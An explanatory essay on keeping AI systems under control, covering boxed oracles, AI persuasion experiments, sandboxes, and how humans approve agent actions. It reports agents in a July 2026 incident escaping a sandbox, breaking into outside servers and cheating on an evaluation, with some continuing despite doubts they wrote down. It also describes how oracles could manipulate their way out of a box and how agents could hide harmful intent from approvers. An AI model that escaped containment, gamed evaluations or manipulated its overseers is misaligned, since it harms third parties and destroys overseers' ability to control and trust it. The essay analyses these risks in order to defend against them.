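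Free text removes the guarantee almost completely. A 100-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 1,024 words can convey up to 10 bits per word, or 1,000 bits in total, and the number of possible answers has 302 digits. Most of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to vet.

An oracle's wording can affect outcomes even when the content of its answer is fixed. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that an oracle with a lot of freedom in phrasing its answer may pick a phrasing that makes the prediction come true. For example, "few people have signed up so far" and "seats are still available" can describe the same lecture but have opposite effects on attendance.

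Having the assistant fill in a form is a useful compromise. For a travel booking, it enters a train, a hotel and a date, and a program rejects anything that isn't in the timetable or hotel database, then calculates the price from its own data. Nobody has to read each answer, and most of the guarantee from a narrow action space survives as long as the form has no box for comments. But a form doesn't work for essays, diagnoses with explanations or computer programs, which are much of what people use language models for.

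### An oracle acts through its readers

*Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong and colleagues, 2012) describes an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. Boxing means confining a system so that its answers are its only way of affecting anything. The main objection is that an oracle may be able to escape through its answers alone. Drawing on the 2012 paper, Armstrong and O'Rourke list ways an oracle might get itself released from a perfect box: social manipulation, pretended benevolence, blackmail, bribery, and answers that subtly change the world until someone lets it out.

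Steve Byrnes once defended oracles with the rule that advanced AI may do nothing "except output pixels onto a screen". He liked that the rule is simple and that outside auditors would have some chance of checking it, whereas nobody could say exactly how cautious an agent has to be. A commenter objected that the pixels also change the brain of whoever reads them. Byrnes replied that he was assuming someone had already built an oracle that doesn't give manipulative answers. So an auditor who confirms that a machine is connected only to a screen still doesn't know whether its answers are manipulative.

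Evidence about persuasion used to be thin. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal games in which one person played the oracle and tried to talk another into releasing it, and the "oracle" won surprisingly often. Much better evidence now exists about persuasion by AI systems, although it concerns politics and charity rather than escape.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI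 system about a non-political topic, and the researchers measured each persuader's effect against that group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

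All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned to spend eight hours with a coaching tool, which showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

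The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with the control group, people gave 6.6p more on average after talking to a canvasser and 21.3p more after talking to Claude Opus 4.6. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It averaged 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as the number of inaccurate claims a partner made had almost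 no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that the partner had lied.

That result supports the idea behind low-bandwidth oracles, since the AI was less persuasive when its replies were shorter. But with replies cut to under a fifth of their length, it was still about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. At roughly 10 bits per word, one of the shortened replies carried about 550 bits. An oracle limited to a short paragraph is quicker to read but can still be quite persuasive.

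The effects faded. Among people who answered again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found no effect on a new decision to donate, but Save the Children had kept the first donations. Even a temporary effect is enough if it convinces a reader to release an oracle or approve an irreversible payment.

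The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, so the experiments measure its ability to do so, not whether it would try unasked. The participants were online volunteers with at most a pound at stake. A supervisor who has been warned that the system may try to manipulate them should be harder to persuade, and talking someone into breaking a security rule is different from shifting their view of a policy by 13 points. Still, the objection to boxing no longer depends on imagining a superintelligence, because ordinary commercial models can already out-argue prepared experts through a text box. A developer who relies on a reader's judgment as the last barrier has to allow for that.

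### Permissions and sandboxes

Agents need a wider action space than oracles, so developers limit what they can do with permissions and sandboxes. A permission specifies which operations a program will carry out for the agent, such as reading a calendar but not deleting it. A sandbox is an isolated computer on which the agent can run code without affecting anything outside. Neither requires the agent's reasoning to be readable. For example, a bank can decline a £140 payment on a card with a £100 limit without knowing why an agent tried to make it.

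But someone has to write the limit correctly and enforce it. If the £100 limit applies to each payment, the assistant can make ten payments of £90. Telling a system to stay within a boundary doesn't enforce it, as UK AISI's tests of Astra showed. Whoever runs the system can also remove a limit. Byrnes worried that a rogue employee could easily alter a capable agent so that it stopped asking for permission. He thought an oracle would be harder to convert, but probably not much harder.

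Flaws in the software may also let the system do things outside *L*, the set of actions the developer intends to allow. Moving the search inside the model doesn't add to these flaws, but a better search, wherever it runs, is more likely to find and exploit them.

That happened in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" in a statement to Fortune (*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). It published its account a month later in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, but the models found flaws it didn't know about.

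The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to attempts to cheat on the evaluation by finding solutions elsewhere. Agents were especially persistent when working on the 198 of 898 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part, but others wrote down the same doubt and continued.

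The sandbox didn't depend on anyone reading the agents' reasoning. Once it had failed, reading that reasoning was one of the few protections left, but OpenAI wasn't running its chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations. OpenAI says the monitoring it had in late August would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. By then, however, it had used what it learned from the incident to make a monitor better at recognising such behaviour, so the monitors available in July might have done less well.

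The company had some warning even without a monitor. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent had internet access it wasn't supposed to have. The people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise how much this mattered, and the evaluations resumed. Somebody had read a record of the problem, but the information didn't reach the people who could have stopped the runs in time.

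OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It has also added layers of isolation, so that an agent that breaks through one doesn't automatically reach the internet. Like repeated reviews of a plan, these layers help most if they fail independently.

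### Approving an action without seeing the reasons

A developer can have a person or program approve each action an agent takes, which is a middle option between a sandbox that blocks everything and letting the agent act freely. If the model searches through options internally instead of in reviewable steps, the approver still sees the tool calls but can no longer see the rejected alternatives or the reasons for the choice, and how much this matters depends on the action.

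| What the Leeds assistant asks to do | What the approver needs to know | Can they judge the action on its face? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay £140 on a card with a £100 limit | The limit | Yes |
| Book a hotel for the wrong night | The date of the lecture | Yes, if they have the date |
| Book the Station Hotel for £60 | What else was available, and why the assistant preferred this | Only in part |
| Keep the guest list in a format that only the assistant can read | What the format is for, and what it will cost to change later | No |

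An approver can judge an action without seeing the agent's reasoning when someone could have written the rule in advance and the facts needed to apply it are in the request or the approver's own records. Software can apply such rules, and unlike people, it doesn't lose concentration after dozens of requests. Many of the worst actions can be judged this way. For example, breaking into another company's servers without permission is wrong whatever the agent's reasons, and a reviewer can recognise it from the commands. When OpenAI ran the automated review system from its public products on some of the runs from July, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. The company doesn't say what share it flagged or how many harmless actions it would have stopped.

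The guest list is a harder case. The assistant may have picked the format because it is fast, or because it will make switching to another assistant next year difficult for the organiser, and the request looks the same either way. Many software choices are similar. For example, a coding agent might set a website to keep its users logged in for 30 days, which may be a sensible convenience for a recipe site but a serious weakness for a clinic. An agent trying to leave an opening for an attacker would write the same line of code as one trying to save people some typing. An approver who knows a lot about clinics can reject the setting without knowing why the agent chose it. One who doesn't will probably approve it, and other parts of the site may depend on it by the time the harm appears.

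The approver can reconstruct some of the missing information. For example, the organiser can look up hotel prices for the same night and find out whether the Station Hotel was a good deal. This shows the alternatives but not why the assistant passed over them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest comparing an oracle's choices with random ones when a single result can't show whether a choice was right. If an oracle picks one research project from a list, people fund that project and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The organiser could do the same over twenty trips, sometimes sending a speaker to a randomly chosen hotel from the approved list. If the assistant's choices are no better than the random ones, its preference for the Station Hotel isn't serving the speakers. The method costs money, takes time, and works only for choices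 that are safe to get wrong. It would also miss a choice that does well on everything the organiser measures but also serves another purpose.

An approval request is safer if a program fills in the payee, amount and date from the tool call than if the assistant writes its own justification. Letting the assistant explain itself would give it back the free text that a narrow action space takes away. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people were persuaded by the number of claims, accurate or not, so a long justification might get a bad booking approved more easily than no justification.

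The assistant's reasoning can go to a different reader, who can stop an action but not approve one. If the reasoning misleads that reader, the organisation loses one chance to catch a bad action, but the action still has to pass a check by someone the assistant had no opportunity to persuade.
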